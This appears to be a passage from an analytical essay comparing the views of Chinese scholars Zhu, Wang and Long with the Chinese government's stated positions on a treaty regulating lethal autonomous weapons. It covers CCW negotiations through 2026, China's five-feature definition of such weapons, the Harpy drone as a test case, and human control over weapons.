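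| Summit | Countries that signed | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 60 of more than 80 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Did not sign | Signed |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

All three texts were non-binding. Zhu and Wang had expected difficulty with a treaty, but they also thought countries were becoming more aware of the legal and moral risks. If so, this awareness did not make governments more willing to sign even a non-binding text.

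Their forecast about the treaty has held so far. The GGE's three-year mandate ended in September 2026 with a report. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), those two countries had heavily weakened it. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants binding rules, so the account is partisan, but news agencies reported much the same about what happened next.

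In November the CCW's members met in Geneva for their review conference. Seven countries had proposed negotiations on a set of rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Three of them, Austria, Belgium and Ireland, belong to the European Union, so Zhu and Wang's account of a European camp no longer fits the whole bloc. Midway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters of a binding agreement in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The final tally was around 100, and the opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel, according to Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

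According to Løvold, the text began as a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By the early hours of Saturday, 21 November, the protocol had become "an instrument", though delegates were still to "negotiate" it and it was to include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. At 3:30 in the morning, "negotiate" became "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed. The conference thus promised to work out an instrument by consensus by 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding. Farge reports that the Swiss chair called this a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new law called it disappointing.

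Zhu and Wang were therefore right that the United States and Russia would stand in the way, though this was a safe prediction given the consensus rule and both countries' known positions. They put most of the blame on the United States, but Russia was harder to persuade in the last hours at Geneva. Russia's exclusion from The Hague explains little, because Russia had a full seat at the CCW and used it to block the agenda on the opening day. Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat who told a UN debate in May 2023 that many delegations put human control first but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

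Farge reports that some observers and former military officials now want states to consider negotiating outside the CCW. Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, without the United States, Russia or China. Zhu and Long count the bans on both weapons among the successes of arms control, although these cases are hard to square with their point that major military powers led most successful bans. A treaty made this way would avoid the veto, but it would not bind the three powers whose talks Zhu and Wang thought most necessary unless they joined.

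## Where Zhu and the Chinese government agree and differ

Zhu and Wang did not place the Chinese government in any of their camps in 2023. The government has set out its position on a treaty in UN papers and official statements. It supports banning some autonomous weapons but defines that group very narrowly.

### The official position since 2016

China supported a legally binding protocol as early as the CCW's 2016 review conference, according to a machine-generated summary of *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review*. The summary is from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies.

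In April 2018 China gave the GGE a position paper that defined LAWS by five features, listed as lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effect and "evolution", meaning that the weapon learns and expands its abilities beyond what people expect. Kania noted in Lawfare that the paper did not support a binding agreement. Yet on 13 April, days after its release, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) added China to its list of countries calling for a ban, which grew to 26 at that meeting.

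China's delegates told the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that they supported a ban on using such weapons, but not on developing or producing them. In *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), a commentary for the American think tank CNAS, Kania points out that the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the day of the announcement. China was still more open to new law than France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States, which all rejected negotiations. But it did not join Austria, Brazil and Chile when they proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument later that year, according to the document list of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

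China's next paper, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), covered military AI in general. It called for human control of weapons, human responsibility for what they do, and training for their operators. It also called for a "universal international regime" but did not propose a ban on any weapon.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) used the five features, which had defined LAWS as a whole in 2018, to define only "unacceptable" systems. States could ban these through a legal instrument modelled on the protocol on blinding lasers. An "acceptable" system could be highly autonomous as long as it always remained under human control, people could suspend it at any time, and it complied with IHL. Each country would choose how to regulate acceptable systems.

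China repeated this two-part scheme in May 2024, in a reply that the UN published in the Secretary-General's 2024 report on LAWS. China wanted states to agree on a definition first, then design controls and negotiate a binding instrument, all within the CCW and by consensus. It also doubted that existing IHL was sufficient, because it was uncertain whether LAWS could distinguish targets or judge proportionality. Zhu and Long had raised the same doubts in 2019.

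Since then China has put less emphasis on a ban. In April 2025 it sent the UN a Ministry of Foreign Affairs paper on military AI, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), which repeats the principles of human control and responsibility. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW that November, calls for "substantive progress as soon as possible" on LAWS but mentions neither the five features nor a binding instrument. Much of that paper is about landmines and the CCW in general, so the omission is only weak evidence that China has changed its mind.

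The latest statement came from the defence ministry on 11 March 2026, when its spokesperson, Jiang Bin, answered a question about American military AI and warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". In the ministry's Chinese text, Jiang says that people must lead in military uses of AI. The ministry's English version adds that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, and Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) used that stronger wording for readers abroad. The addition matches what China had told the UN since 2021, so it is probably not a new policy.

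### The argument over the narrow definition

China's best argument for a narrow definition is the practical one that the technology behind LAWS also has civilian uses, and that a broader discussion brings in more objections and makes agreement harder. China adds that autonomy is harmless in some parts of a military operation. A reconnaissance drone may fly itself without deciding to kill anyone, so a general ban on autonomy could deprive countries of legitimate defences for no humanitarian gain.

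The laser protocol partly supports this argument because it shows that states can agree to ban a specific kind of weapon. But Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues warn against concluding from it that states will ban autonomous weapons completely. The protocol's ban is limited, and a country could still use a high-energy laser against satellites.

Critics object that China's definition excludes almost everything that armies might use. Kania wrote in Lawfare that it was very narrow, with many exclusions. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, argue that China repeatedly supports a legal ban while promoting an understanding of LAWS that protects the uses of AI it considers beneficial. They attribute this ambivalence to competing practices in China's economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy. If they are right,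 a researcher at a military university and a diplomat in Geneva could differ without either defying the government.

China replies that the definition only looks narrow today. The forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes a study, apparently Qiao-Franco and Bode's, that included interviews with Chinese delegates to the GGE. The delegates expected rapid progress to soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. If they are right, a ban that covers no current weapon could still prevent a dangerous one, and states may find it easier to give up a weapon they do not yet own.

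This reply explains why a treaty should cover weapons with no human oversight, but not why states should ban such weapons only if they are also indiscriminate and keep learning. China's 2022 proposal covers systems with all five features. A weapon that kills regardless of its target would already break the law of war, so on that point the ban would mostly repeat existing law.

Other governments that want a limited ban would apply it to weapons that meet fewer conditions than China requires. In its reply in the Secretary-General's report, France would ban a lethal autonomous weapon on any one of four grounds, including a complete absence of human control. Germany's definition, in its reply in the same report, resembles China's because it covers systems that people cannot interrupt and that can change their own instructions, but it does not require them to be indiscriminate. Germany also wants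 the GGE to agree on rules for other weapons with autonomous functions, while China would leave the measures for those weapons to each country.

### The Harpy under both definitions

The two definitions are so far apart that the Harpy is fully autonomous under Zhu and Long's but not under China's list.

| Feature | What China means by it | Does the Harpy have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive, and the means, to kill | Yes, since its warhead can kill a radar's crew |
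| Autonomy | No human intervention or control throughout the task | Yes, if the task begins at launch |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started | Yes, if it has no abort link |
| Indiscriminate effect | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, because it seeks radar signals |
| Evolution | Learns from its surroundings and exceeds human expectations | No, because it follows a fixed program |

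On any reasonable reading, the weapon lacks at least one of the required features, because it does not learn and its attacks depend on the target. Some of these answers are still debatable. If the "task" includes planning the mission, a person has taken part in it. A critic could also call the weapon partly indiscriminate, because it cannot detect whether a radar is beside a hospital.

The Harpy therefore falls outside China's 2018 definition of LAWS and is not "unacceptable" under the 2022 scheme. A version that nobody could recall would fit neither of the scheme's two categories, because people must be able to suspend an "acceptable" system at any time. China said that its list was not exhaustive and asked for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. It could use those criteria to bring such a weapon into one of the categories, but adding to the features a weapon must have to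 be banned would make the ban narrower.

The two definitions conflict if both are meant to determine which weapons a treaty should cover. Zhu and Long don't say that theirs is meant for that. They use Scharre's categories to explain how weapons work, and someone can call the Harpy fully autonomous without wanting to ban it. Zhu could clarify whether the definitions conflict by saying whether a treaty should ban weapons like the Harpy, or only weapons with all five features in China's definition.

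### Who decides, and when

Zhu and Long ask for human control of life-and-death decisions, while China's UN papers mostly concern control of the weapon. According to the Foreign Ministry's 2021 paper, "relevant weapon systems must be under human control", and countries must try to ensure that people can suspend these systems at any time. Neither that paper nor the 2022 working paper requires a person to approve each strike.

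The review and the Chinese government agree that a human should be able to stop the weapon. The review's human fail-safe is close to the government's demand for a power to suspend. A person on the loop who can switch the weapon off would satisfy the official wording and all but the strictest reading of the review.

The official wording is stricter in one respect. Under the loosest reading of the review, limits set before launch would be enough, but under China's 2022 paper somebody must still be able to suspend the weapon after launch. This matters most when an enemy jams communications. A weapon that loses its link in flight no longer meets China's test, and the government does not explain whether it should then return home, destroy itself or carry on with the attack.

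Other official phrases are looser. The 2021 paper calls for "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life, so some of that interaction could happen during design and testing. The word "relevant" also leaves it unclear which systems need human control at all.

Jiang's remark about algorithms and life and death is closest to the review's wording. Jiang also opposed letting AI "excessively affect war decisions". Zhu's 2025 essay, which refers to AI "decision-making subjects", is more favorable to AI involvement in decisions. Zhu's position need not contradict the official principle that a human is the "final subject of responsibility", because a government can let a machine decide and still hold a person responsible. Jiang's word "excessively" also leaves room for much of what Zhu recommends.

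Zhu and the Chinese government therefore differ in emphasis. They would disagree in substance if Zhu said that a person must approve every strike, or that a weapon may keep attacking after it loses contact with its operators.

### Wanting a treaty and expecting one

Zhu's pessimism is compatible with official policy. China has said what kind of agreement it would support, and it can want that agreement even though Zhu and Wang do not expect one. Zhu does not say in his texts whether China should sign a treaty.

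China is hard to place in the camps that Zhu and Wang describe. Like the developing countries, it says it wants a binding instrument, but it wants a narrow one, and in 2018 it wanted the instrument not to cover development and production. It also insists on consensus and on settling the definition first, which would let any state that dislikes a treaty delay it by continuing to argue about the definition. Several governments told the Secretary-General that negotiations could begin without a precise definition.

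This awkward position may explain why Zhu and Wang left China out, or they may have taken its position for granted because they were writing in a Chinese newspaper. Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues also think a binding treaty is far off. They expect that even if the developing countries obtain a new protocol, it will probably not require the strict human control those countries want.

In a 2020 paper, Long Kun and Xu Nengwu, two scholars at Zhu's university, NUDT, advised preparing for the possibility that the talks would fail. Zhu was not an author of the paper, and its advice is not evidence of Zhu's view. But the paper suggests that a researcher at NUDT could discuss the subject in print, so censorship alone is unlikely to explain why Zhu's texts offer no such advice.

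China has so far given up little by supporting a treaty. China does not appear in Løvold's account of the November 2026 conference. While Russia and the United States are blocking a treaty, China does not have to show whether it would accept one that restricted its own weapons.

Zhu does not say whether a treaty is desirable. A proper comparison with the government's position would require knowing whether Zhu favours a binding ban, and whether Zhu thinks it should cover development as well as use.

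### Blaming Washington and preferring the UN

Zhu and the government agree most clearly in their criticism of the United States. In the 2021 position paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposed "overstretching the notion of national security" and "man-made barriers" in science and technology, without naming a country. Zhu and Wang repeated the complaint about technology barriers but named Washington. Jiang's 2026 statement goes further and responds to American operations against Venezuela and Iran, in which the US military reportedly used AI extensively.

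Zhu and the Chinese government differ in what they are willing to say publicly about Russia. Zhu and Wang criticise it, but the official papers and Jiang's statement contain no criticism. This doesn't show that Chinese diplomats see Russia's conduct differently from Zhu and Wang.

Zhu and the Chinese government also both prefer to hold talks at the UN, but the government specifically favors the CCW. In its 2024 reply, China warned that moving the talks to another forum could widen divisions and waste years of work. Its November 2025 paper called the CCW "the most appropriate forum". Unlike the CCW, the UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote. Fiji told the Secretary-General that states should move beyond the GGE and negotiate in the General Assembly.

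Zhu's 2025 essay refers only to the UN and does not choose between these bodies. Zhu and Wang also welcomed the first REAIM summit and proposed three-way talks, both outside the UN. Neither position conflicts with the government's. The government signed the summit's call to action and, in its April 2025 submission, welcomed "inclusive platforms for discussion by all parties".

Zhu and the Chinese government might disagree about what to do if the CCW remains deadlocked. China says it prefers to stay in the CCW and keep the consensus rule. If Zhu still regards Russia and the United States as the main obstacles, any disagreement would depend on whether Zhu would support negotiations without those two countries' consent, either in the General Assembly or outside the UN.
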